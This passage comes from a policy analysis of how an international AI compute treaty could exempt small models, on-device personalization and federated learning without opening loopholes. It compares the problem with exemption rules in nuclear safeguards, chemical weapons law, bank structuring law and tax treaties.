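The same rule would exempt some very large language models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose such a model has 300 million shared weights and 300 experts with 300 million weights each, for a total of about 90 billion. If it uses two experts for each token, only 900 million weights are active, which puts it below a floor of 1 billion. The developer could add more experts, and so more knowledge, without changing the active count. Counting all the parameters would cover both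 this model and the recommender.

Drafters could instead exclude embedding tables from the parameter count. That would exempt most recommenders but barely change the count for a large language model, whose tables hold a small share of its parameters. Drafters would need a definition of an embedding table that a developer couldn't stretch to cover the rest of a model.

Adapters raise a similar difficulty. When a phone trains an adapter of a few million weights on a model with 3 billion, the treaty could count either number. If it counts the 3 billion, the training is above a floor of 1 billion weights, even though it changes only the adapter. A floor this low would then fail to exempt the personal models that an exemption for on-device learning is supposed to protect.

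If the treaty counts only the adapter, it exempts changes to much larger models. Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters, stored in matrices of 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns. A rank-8 adapter has 2 × 8 × 8,000 = 128,000 weights for each matrix of 64 million, or 0.2 percent, which is about 200 million weights for the whole model. The developer could raise the rank to almost 40 before the adapter reached 1 billion weights. This rule would allow many of the changes that the MIRI draft's post-training limit is meant to stop.

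Counting the weights that changed can also give very different totals for the same training. Merging a finished adapter into the large model may change every weight in the adapted matrices, so training that counted as 200 million weights before the merge would count as up to 100 billion after it.

The European Commission avoids the choice by using a compute threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, regardless of how many weights change. That works well for customer fine-tuning under a law about documentation, but it is much too permissive for a treaty like MIRI's. For an original model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^23, more than three times the draft treaty's limit for post-training.

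The student competition's brief tried to close another gap by including "combinations of models". Otherwise, a developer could build one product from ten models of 400 million parameters each and stay below the limit of 500 million. But the phrase could also cover federated learning. If 10,000 phones each train a copy of a keyboard model with 6.4 million parameters, and the copies count as a combination, the total is 64 billion. A phone app that uses separate small models to recognize speech, translate it and answer a question might also be a combination. Often nobody knows during training which models a company will later combine, so the floor would lose one of its main attractions, a parameter count that is fixed in advance.

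The table applies both ways of counting to a floor of 1 billion parameters.

| Case | Widest count | Narrowest count | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard model | 10 million | 10 million | Yes |
| Personal adapter on a phone | 3 billion | A few million | Only if the treaty counts just the adapter |
| Recommender | 64 billion | About 10 million | Only if the treaty counts active parameters |
| Mixture of experts | 90 billion | 900 million | Only if the treaty counts active parameters |
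| Adapter on a large language model | 100 billion | 200 million | Only if the treaty counts just the adapter |

### Where a floor helps

A floor is useful as one of several conditions, but its effect depends on whether those conditions are for covering a model or exempting it. Biden's order and recital 98 list conditions for covering a model. A model escapes if it fails any one of them, so each added condition gives developers another way out. Under a law that mainly requires companies to provide information, an occasional escape may do little harm, and the Commission can still treat a smaller model as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks. A treaty meant to stop a single dangerous run can't allow as many ways out.

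A treaty is safer if it exempts a model only when the model meets every condition for exemption. If the conditions were few parameters and little compute, a keyboard model would easily qualify. The 0.6-billion-parameter model in the Commission's list would not, because its training took 13 times the Monitored Threshold. A small adapter trained at length on a very large model would not qualify either, as long as the treaty counted the underlying model.

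A size-based exemption is easiest to justify for very small models. A keyboard model with 10 million parameters takes up about 20 megabytes, and everything it learns has to fit in that space, however long Google trains it. The compute limit for such models could therefore probably stay where it is while the limit for larger ones falls. Otherwise, a threshold lowered every year would eventually restrict the training of keyboard models.

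That argument supports a floor of perhaps 50 or 100 million parameters, much lower than any of the precedents. It would sit between Google's keyboard models and the smallest language model in the Commission's list, which is 60 times as large. The numbers are a judgment, since nobody has measured how dangerous a model of 100 million parameters could become. The authority would have to review them as small models improve. Google's move to training on servers may also produce keyboard models above the floor.

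A floor this low would not exempt personal language models on phones or recommenders. For personal models, a compute limit that counts each phone's model separately would work better. Exempting recommenders would require a test of what the model can do. The Commission's guidelines include such a test, which excludes models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather, even if their training took 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would need to examine each model to apply the test, which is far more practical for a few hundred large companies than for a billion phones.

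## How could an exemption hide a prohibited run?

A developer could use an exemption for routine updates to train a model that the treaty bans. It could split the run into pieces that each stay below a threshold, declare general training to be personalization, or merge millions of small, legal updates into one general model. Splitting is the best documented of these methods, because several groups have openly trained large models on scattered computers. Merging is the most speculative but would be the hardest to detect.

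### Splitting a run

In banking, structuring means breaking a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report, which is itself an offense in some countries. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) applies the idea to AI. In compute structuring, a developer divides a training run into smaller workloads and runs them in parallel with different cloud providers.

A developer can also split a run over time. The MIRI draft treats post-training as a separate run, so a developer could train a model with just under 10^22 FLOP, stop, and continue from the saved weights as a new run. About a hundred such runs add up to the 10^24 FLOP that the draft bans.

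A rule that counts all updates that end in the same weights covers both kinds of splitting, but enforcing it requires somebody to know that the pieces belong together. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that a cloud provider's billing records don't cover other providers or a company's own machines. Ansari also finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

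Splitting a run doesn't reduce the computation it needs, as Kryś and colleagues stress. The largest set of chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. To finish sooner, a developer would need many sets of chips to train one model together, and those sets would have to exchange training updates.

Many people split training for ordinary reasons. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Morgridge Institute for Research who break large AI training jobs into "small bites" and spread them across the country because they can't get a supercomputer to themselves. A ban on splitting would prohibit their work, but a rule that adds up the pieces would affect them only if the total were large.

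### Training with rare synchronization

In the usual way of training on many machines, each machine holds a copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own share of the data. The machines then average their gradients before any of them takes the next step. Inside a data center this exchange takes a fraction of a second. Over home internet connections it would be hopeless. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a typical home can upload about 60 megabits per second. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, sending and receiving one full-precision update would take:

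2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 8 days

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years.

Local training avoids most of the exchanges between machines. Each machine takes many steps alone, then shares only the total change in its weights. The machines or a central server average these changes, and each machine starts again from the result. Gboard's federated rounds follow the same cycle but train on people's typing instead of general text. If the machines merge after every 500 steps instead of after every step, they send 500 times less data. "DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models," the 2023 paper that introduced a widely used version of the method, found only a small loss of quality at that interval.

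Machines can also compress each update by sending only the largest changes and rounding them. They keep the remainder and add it to the next update, so small changes are eventually sent too. Owners of scattered servers trained the language model Covenant-72B over the internet in return for rewards. They merged their work every 30 steps and compressed each update more than 146-fold, which together reduced the data they sent by a factor of about 30 × 146 ≈ 4,400.

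The drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart between merges, and quality falls as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data center to train an equally good model, though this extrapolates far beyond eight machines.

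### What public runs have achieved

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates computers in several places, from decentralized training, in which many contributors supply the computers and nobody is in central control. People often confuse the two in policy debates. A company that hid a run behind a phone app would be doing distributed training, so a treaty authority would at least know whom to question.

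By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models did worse on tests than others of their size. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describe two later efforts that were larger or more open. The compute figures in the table assume 6 operations per parameter per token.

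| Run | Parameters | Training text | Compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 at once |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 per round |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 over 40 days |

All three runs exceeded the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold, and Covenant-72B reached almost half of the level at which the draft bans training. Covenant-72B answered 67.1 percent of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B and 32.7 percent for INTELLECT-1. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in a data center on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B's result is respectable but far from the state of the art. Its contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time, then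 spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, but each had to supply a server with several data-center chips.

Pluralis-8B came closer to using ordinary people's equipment. Most of its contributors had consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For the same amount of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as much text as data-center chips would have. Avraham and colleagues cut the model into seven consecutive stages. Each machine held one stage and passed intermediate results to the next, so no participant ever had all the weights. A model-size floor based on what each participant holds would count an average of 1.2 billion parameters instead of 8.6 billion, and more stages would lower the figure further. The floor therefore has to apply to the whole model, even if nobody holds all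 of it.

Decentralized training has advanced quickly. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) listed five requirements for it: working over ordinary internet connections, handling models too large for any one machine, letting machines come and go, resisting sabotage, and coping with unequal hardware. No system at the time met all five. The Pluralis run, on which Long also worked, met most of them but still relied on one central gatekeeper to admit machines and check their software. An authority could try to stop such a run by targeting that gatekeeper.

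At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models. Decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest models, so at those rates they would take five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI doubts their organizers could gather enough chips to do so this decade. This is reassuring for a treaty that bans training only above 10^27 FLOP, but much less so for the MIRI draft, whose ban starts at 10^24. A run twice the size of Covenant-72B would be close to that limit, and at 20-fold growth a year, decentralized runs double in size about every three months.

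Post-training is even easier to spread out, because machines that only generate answers don't need to exchange gradients with the others. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run on a model with 32 billion parameters, more than 800 machines helped generate the answers the model learned from. These machines used four times as much computation as the ones that updated the weights, so a treaty that counted only weight updates would have missed 80 percent of the total. However, Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than the model it started from, though the scattered hardware may not be the cause.

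### Why phones are a poor substitute

Large server sites can train a model together almost as fast as a single data center. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of single-site speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

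Phones are much worse at this. Better software is reducing the problems caused by slow uploads, dropouts and mixed hardware. Memory limits are harder to overcome, and software can do little about batteries and heat.

In ordinary local training, every machine has to hold the whole model. Covenant-72B's weights alone take 144 GB at 16 bits each, while an iPhone app can use about 6 GB. Splitting a model into stages, as Pluralis did, avoids this. But a phone that holds one stage can't train alone for half an hour and then report back. The phones would need to stay connected the whole time, because every batch of text has to pass through all the stages and back.

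Compression has made upload speed matter less. At 60 megabits per second, a phone would need about 27 minutes to upload a full-precision update to a model with 3 billion parameters, but only about 11 seconds with the compression used in Covenant-72B.

Heat and battery life limit how much arithmetic a phone can do. Geyko and colleagues measured a steady speed of about 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second on an iPhone. At that speed, a million phones that each trained for three hours a night would do as much work as about 640 H100s running all day at 30 percent of their peak speed. If the merging losses that Epoch AI describes kept growing at the same rate up to a million copies, the phones would need about 15 times as much computation as a data center for the same result, so they would be worth only about 40 H100s. On an iPhone, each owner would also have to keep the app open with the screen on.

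Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, shows a similar pattern. At its peak, it simulated proteins on about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors. Kryś and colleagues calculate that the graphics processors did about 94 percent of the arithmetic.

Phones also drop out constantly, and most of those available for Google's Japanese keyboard model never contributed to it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google DeepMind team, describes a way to train through such interruptions. A central server merges the updates that arrive in time, counting those from machines that have processed more text more heavily. Late machines receive the new weights when they return. In a simulation of 2.4 million failure-prone chips, 16 groups of chips working this way spent 86 percent of their time on useful training, compared with 40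 percent for a single group that had to stay in step. Each group was a large cluster, though, and coordinating 16 clusters is easier than coordinating a million phones.

Mixed hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. In tests with a model of about 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others. Training suffered when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in a merge, but recovered once the system removed the failing machines.

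An exemption that covered only computation on people's own phones would be hard to abuse on a large scale, at least for now. If an exemption for "federated learning" also covered servers, a developer could use much better hardware for a prohibited run.

### Declaring general training as personalization

A treaty that exempts personalization gives developers a reason to describe other training as personalization. Barnett notes that if a treaty allows some training, such as small runs or runs for narrow and safe purposes, monitors must be able to verify that chips run only the approved work. Ansari reports that software trained to tell AI training from other computing by power use, network traffic and chip activity was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs. But researchers had not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when a developer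 spreads training across several providers.

Even a perfect detector of this kind could not show whether a run qualified for the exemption, because personalizing a model and improving it in general are both training. The chips do the same arithmetic in both cases, but the data and the capabilities of the finished model differ.

Relabelling is more plausible on a company's servers than on phones. Suppose a company trains a personal adapter for each of a billion customers in its own data centers, and each adapter takes 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP a month, as in the earlier phone example. If the treaty counts each customer's model separately, all of this training is exempt, although it totals 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP a month. A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP would use little more than half as much compute as one month of the exempt training. If the company mislabelled just 1 percent of the monthly total, the hidden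 training would exceed the Monitored Threshold.

An exemption could hide a prohibited run even if the company is acting in good faith. Cursor updates all the weights of its Composer model every few hours based on users' reactions. It could sincerely call this adapting a product to the people who use it, but the updates improve a general model for writing software that every customer receives. An exemption for "updates based on user feedback" would cover Composer however capable it became. Limiting the exemption to updates that stay with one user would exclude it.

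### Merging updates that were legal

Merging could hide a prohibited run because every update may be legal when a phone makes it. In the example of a billion phones, a rule that adds up the computation behind updates ending in the same weights exempts every personal model. If the company later averages the changes into one shared model, the same rule counts 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP toward that model, which is more than the draft allows for any training. The averaging itself takes little computation, because adding up a billion adapters of 5 million weights each takes 5 × 10^15 operations, about as much as three phones use in a month. A monitor looking for heavy computation would therefore miss the merge that turned a billion personal models into one large training run.

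The worry that an exemption could hide a prohibited run comes mostly from arguments about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after release. AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that once models can learn on the job as people do, a developer could combine what all the copies have learned across the economy. He thinks this could produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even without better algorithms (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) adds that safety regulation assumes a clean boundary between training and deployment, which continual learning would remove.

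*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises the related worry that a model that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behavior. Malicious users might feed it bad data, or it might accidentally lose its safety training as it learns other things.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. The same paper gives this as the reason current language models stay largely fixed after release. Experts disagree about how long that will last. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel doubted that anyone would solve continual learning within the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, who leads Safe Superintelligence, agreed that its absence was a major bottleneck. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites recent research as a sign that learning through weight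 updates may be closer than people assume. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. These are forecasts, and Sutton is talking about his own method.

Experiments only partly support the merging argument. Google's keyboard models show that averaging updates from millions of people works for one narrow task. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B show that averaging works for general language models, but their contributors trained on public web text and merged their copies often. None of these runs turned millions of people's personal models into a more capable general one. The personal updates may also contain little that is useful to merge. In tests by Geyko and colleagues, people with short histories gained little from personalization.

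Updates from different people can also cancel out. Suppose one person writes formally and another doesn't, and their phones change the same weight by +0.30 and −0.30. The average is zero, so the shared model learns nothing from either change. If both phones also change another weight by +0.10 because both people have started using the same new word, that change survives. Averaging therefore keeps what people have in common and discards much of what made each model personal. Patel's argument requires the shared model to keep more than this, since the valuable experience is often what one accountant or engineer knows and most others don't.

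Differential privacy adds noise that prevents the shared model from learning a skill that only one person has demonstrated. The noise also affects large models more than small ones, because the server adds it to every weight while the maximum overall size of each phone's update stays the same. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 3 billion weights gets about 22 times as much as a keyboard model with 6.4 million. Adding more phones reduces the noise in the average, and training only an adapter reduces the number of noisy weights. Someone trying to evade a treaty could also leave the noise out.

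Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old material into new training. Lidin and colleagues made ordinary web text about a quarter of the data in the last stage of pre-training and a fifth in the last stage of fine-tuning to preserve their model's earlier abilities. A company could do the same on its servers after merging personal updates, but that would be substantial general training and would count toward a FLOP threshold.

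A company that already has its users' conversations can train on them directly, which is easier than merging weights. Cursor does this with programmers' reactions, and its gains are measurable but small. The treaty can count that computation like any other training, as long as no exemption excludes it. Merging weights is mainly attractive when the data stay on people's devices, which is the case an exemption for on-device learning protects.

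AI systems can also accumulate experience without any weight updates. *RADE* (2026), a paper on running language models safely, recommends keeping recent facts and users' preferences in a memory outside the model, where an operator can correct or delete them, and changing the weights only rarely and after testing. *Dejavu* (2025) found that updating a robot's weights during use easily led to instability and to failures that were hard to diagnose. In its system, the weights stay frozen and the robot consults a growing record of its successful attempts. The robot's success rate rose as the record grew. If many robots or chatbots shared one such record, each could benefit from what the others had done. A treaty that defines training by weight updates would not cover this, with or without an exemption.

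## How have laws and treaties exempted small quantities?

Drafters in other fields have had to exempt small quantities without letting people avoid the rules by splitting, relabeling or recombining them. Some of their solutions would carry over to AI training, including some from tax treaties and from rules on nuclear material, toxic chemicals and cash deposits. Regulators in Europe and California have also had to decide when further training of an existing model should count.

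### Nuclear material

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material, so that it can detect any diversion to weapons. Diplomats call these checks safeguards. The terms come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 37, a country can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, up to a limit at any one time:

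| Material | Most that one country can exempt |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | 1 kg in total, adjusted for enrichment |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5 percent enrichment | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5 percent enrichment or below | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Enrichment is the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. At 20 percent or more, the IAEA multiplies the uranium's weight by its enrichment. Below 20 percent, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so material that is further from weapons use counts for much less:

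90 percent enriched: 1.1 kg × 0.9 ≈ 1 kg

4 percent enriched: 125 kg × 5 × 0.04² = 1 kg

A country could therefore exempt about 1.1 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 125 kg of typical reactor fuel, but not both.

The limit applies to the whole country, so a thousand laboratories holding 1 gram of exempt plutonium each would use it up. But if the MIRI draft treats each round of post-training as a new run, every round gets its own allowance of 10^22 FLOP. A ceiling on a developer's total exempt training would prevent it from adding up without limit across rounds.

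A national ceiling on training compute would work badly for phones. In the earlier example, 5.6 million phones that each train a personal model use a combined 10^22 FLOP in a month. A large country's phones would exceed any ceiling low enough to constrain a hidden laboratory, even though no phone's model had learned from another's.

Paragraph 38 is a better model for phones. It requires the agreement to provide for reapplying safeguards to exempt material if a country processes or stores it together with safeguarded material. An AI treaty could similarly exempt each personal model while it remained separate, then count the computation behind all of them once a company merged them.

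The nuclear rule applies as soon as the material is stored with safeguarded material, even if no one has processed it. An equivalent rule for AI would end the exemption when a company collects many people's updates on a server, before it averages them. Gboard's server collects updates in every round of federated learning, so Google could not use an exemption written for personal models. It wouldn't need one, because a keyboard model's total compute is thousands of times below the Monitored Threshold.

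The IAEA also learned that one of its exemptions was too broad. From the 1970s it offered countries with little or no nuclear material a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspended most inspection procedures. In 2005 the IAEA reported that 76 countries had a protocol in force and that the old text had let them hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting it. The agency therefore had little way to check whether a country still qualified.

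The IAEA's Board of Governors decided that the small quantities protocol was "a weakness in the safeguards system" but kept it in a stricter form, which the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out. A country using the protocol now has to give the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material and allow inspections. Countries that have a nuclear facility or plan to build one can't use it. An AI treaty could likewise exempt small training runs from routine procedures while keeping the right to ask about them.

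These rules work partly because nobody can copy nuclear material. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, which turns INFCIRC/153 into clauses that a country can sign, relies mainly on keeping accounts of the material. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find only 103 kg, they look for the missing 2 kg. Anyone can easily copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so similar accounts would show nothing missing. Exempting a gram of plutonium also limits the exempt amount to that gram, but an exempt model could be running on a million computers the next day.

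Chips are more like uranium than AI models are, because chips cannot be copied and inspectors can count the hours they run. A ceiling on exempt AI training would therefore have to limit computation rather than the number of models.

Nuclear drafters also knew roughly how much material was dangerous. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough that a country might be able to make a bomb, so an exemption for 1 kg leaves a wide margin. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The computation needed for a given capability also falls every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb.

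### Toxic chemicals and mixtures

The Chemical Weapons Convention's central ban has no minimum quantity. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose, so even a gram of nerve agent meant for an attack is illegal. The convention's weight thresholds only determine which sites have to declare their chemicals and which ones inspectors visit.

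For Schedule 2, a list of chemicals that have some commercial use but could also help someone make weapons, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* gives these annual quantities per site:

| Group | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other chemicals in Part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
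| Part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

The tenfold gap lets inspectors know about many more sites than they have to visit. The MIRI draft has no middle step between reporting nothing and needing approval. A rule requiring only a short declaration at a lower level would be much easier for a company with a routine product to follow.

The convention also makes it harder to avoid a declaration by dividing production among plants or cutting it for a year. A company has to add up the quantities from all the plants on a site. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a UK government guide to annual declarations, gives the example of three plants that produced 20, 25 and 15 kg of a Part A chemical. The total of 60 kg is below the 100 kg threshold, so the company declares nothing. If each plant had produced 40 kg, the company would have to declare all three. A site also has to declare if it exceeded the threshold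 in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next one.

Even Schedule 1, which lists the most dangerous chemicals, has a small exemption. According to FAS's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a laboratory can make less than 100 g a year for medical or other research without declaring it or accepting inspections. The exemption doesn't cover work on protection against chemical weapons, and a country's total stock can never exceed 1 tonne. An AI exemption could likewise combine a limit for each facility, a limit for each country and a restriction on purpose.

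The convention's rules on mixtures are the closest chemical parallel to a small update inside a large model. Mixtures that contain little of a listed chemical generally don't have to be declared, unless enough of the chemical could be recovered easily enough to pose a risk. Members then had to agree on percentages, and the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000) exempts companies from declaring mixtures with 30 percent or less of a chemical from Part B of Schedule 2 or from Schedule 3, which lists chemicals that industry uses in large amounts.

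The more dangerous Part A chemicals have stricter limits, which members adopted in the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009). A mixture with 1 percent or less is exempt. A mixture with more than 1 percent and up to 10 percent is exempt only if the amount of the chemical handled each year is also below the inspection threshold. For example, a company that processes 40 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 2 percent of an ordinary Part A chemical handles 800 kg of the chemical. This is less than 1 tonne, so the company doesn't declare it. At 60 tonnes a year, the company handles 1.2 tonnes of the chemical and is no longer exempt.

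The 1 percent rule has no limit on quantity, so a company could process 500 tonnes of a 1 percent mixture, which contains 5 tonnes of the chemical, without declaring it. The rule resembles a model-size floor, which exempts a small model however long a developer trains it. The rule for the middle range resembles a floor combined with a compute limit. It is the better precedent for an AI treaty because it requires both a low concentration and a small quantity.

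Recovering a chemical from a dilute mixture takes equipment, energy and time, which justifies exempting such mixtures. Recovering a small update from a large model takes almost no work. Anyone who has the original weights can subtract them from the updated ones, which for a model with 3 billion weights takes 3 billion subtractions. An exemption for small adapters therefore can't rely on the adapter being hard to extract. Averaging is more like dilution, because someone who has only the average of a thousand phones' updates can't work out what each phone contributed.

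The chemical limits also took a long time to agree. In May 2000 the members asked for a scientific study so that they could set the Part A limits at their next session, but they did not reach a decision until December 2009. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had put the 2009 limits into national law (*Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*, 2025). If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls almost 20,000-fold in nine years. Drafters of an AI treaty could not leave the exact limits to a later conference that works at that pace.

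### Making the splitting itself illegal

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. Someone with $27,000 in cash could avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000. Congress made that a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans structuring a transaction to evade the reporting rules, trying to, or helping someone else do it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another US law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

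Structuring can be a crime even when the money is legal. The law sets a longer prison sentence for people who also break another law, which implies that the basic offense doesn't require any other crime. The offense covers transactions with "one or more" financial institutions, so a person can't avoid it by using several banks. In an AI treaty, similar wording would cover a developer who spread a training run over several cloud providers and a consultant who planned it.

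A rule that counts all updates ending in the same weights already adds together many runs that a developer has split up, whatever the motive. A ban on structuring, which means splitting up training to stay under a limit, would help where the counting rule has a gap, such as a limit that resets each month. If a developer trained the same model right up to the limit every month, that pattern would be evidence of a plan to evade the limit.

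Motive is harder to infer from split training runs than from split cash deposits. Few people have a good reason to make three $9,000 deposits in one afternoon, while researchers often split training because they can't get enough chips in one place. Banks also see every deposit and keep records about their customers. The next section of the U.S. Code requires them to identify anyone who buys bank checks or money orders with $3,000 or more in cash, and to add up purchases made at about the same time. A cloud provider could keep similar records, but a developer that owns its chips has no comparable intermediary.

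The US law also punishes people. Because a treaty binds governments, each country would have to make splitting a crime under its own law, and a government that was secretly splitting its own training run would be very unlikely to enforce that law against itself.

### Denying the benefit of a disguise

Tax treaties have a problem closer to relabelling. They often reduce the tax on payments between two countries, so a company in a third country may set up a subsidiary in one of them only to get the lower rate. The subsidiary meets every formal condition. In 2017, 68 jurisdictions signed the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent BEPS*, which changes many existing tax treaties at once. BEPS, or base erosion and profit shifting, refers to ways of moving profits to places with low taxes.

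Under the principal purpose test in Article 7, a country refuses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the facts, that getting the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The exception is when granting the benefit would fit the object and purpose of the treaty's rules. The test doesn't require proof of what the taxpayer was thinking, and the only penalty under the article is the loss of the benefit.

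In an AI treaty, this test would treat two companies that both train small models on phones differently. Google trained its keyboard models by federated learning for years before anyone proposed a treaty, so it can't have chosen that method to avoid one. A company that divided a general language model into a thousand "personal" models shortly after a treaty took effect, and planned to merge them later, would probably lose the exemption.

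The object-and-purpose exception is just as important. A developer might shrink its keyboard model from 120 million parameters to 90 million to get the exemption for models below 100 million. But the exemption exists to encourage small models, so the developer should keep it.

Tax lawyers disagree about how far the test reaches. *The PPT in Post-BEPS Tax Treaty Law* argues that it lets officials interpret a treaty in light of its purpose but not add requirements that its drafters never intended. On that reading, inspectors under an AI treaty could not use such a test to ban a recommender they disliked if it met the written conditions and its operator had not arranged anything to get around them.

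The tax convention also has more mechanical rules. It lets countries limit benefits to listed types of taxpayer, such as individuals and companies whose shares trade on a recognized exchange. For some purposes, it also treats businesses as one if one owns at least half of the other or the same owner controls both. A similar ownership rule would stop an AI developer from getting a new compute allowance for every subsidiary, without anyone having to judge its motives.

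Tax authorities can apply a purpose test after the fact, because they can refuse the lower rate and collect the difference. A training run that has produced a dangerous model is much harder to undo, since copies may exist anywhere, so developers would need a ruling before they begin large exempt runs. The United States and China would also have to accept each other's conclusions about motive, which would be hard for rivals to do.

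### Later training in AI law

The European Commission's threshold of a third of the original training compute applies only to outside companies that modify a model, such as an insurer that fine-tunes a model it bought. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, all later training by the original provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model, whether before or after release, including fine-tuning for a special purpose.

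This distinction works well for routine updates. It leaves small customers alone but stops a developer from restarting its compute count by calling the next stage of training a modification, or by hiring a contractor to do it. It works less well for a series of independent companies. If three of them each add 30 percent of the original compute and each company's share counts separately, the model receives 90 percent more training compute, but no company passes the one-third threshold.

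Cursor is an outside modifier of Kimi K2.5 because it built Composer 2.5 on that model. If Cursor's own training used more than a third as much compute as Kimi's, Cursor would become the provider of a new model, and its later updates would count as part of that model's development.

A percentage also requires someone to know the original total, which developers often keep private. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the Commission's fallback for companies that can't find or estimate the total is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for models with systemic risk, the AI Act's most heavily regulated class, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. A treaty that used a percentage would need a similar fallback with much lower numbers, because the figure for systemic-risk models is more than three times the MIRI draft's limit for all training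 and about 33 times its limit for post-training.

The European Commission can be generous because crossing the one-third threshold has limited consequences. A company that crosses it only has to document its own changes and the data it added, although the Commission can now fine providers that don't comply. The Commission also notes that its guidelines are not binding, that it will assess each case individually, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

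California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. A rule that counted only additions larger than a third of the original run would exclude this one, which is 22 percent of the original.

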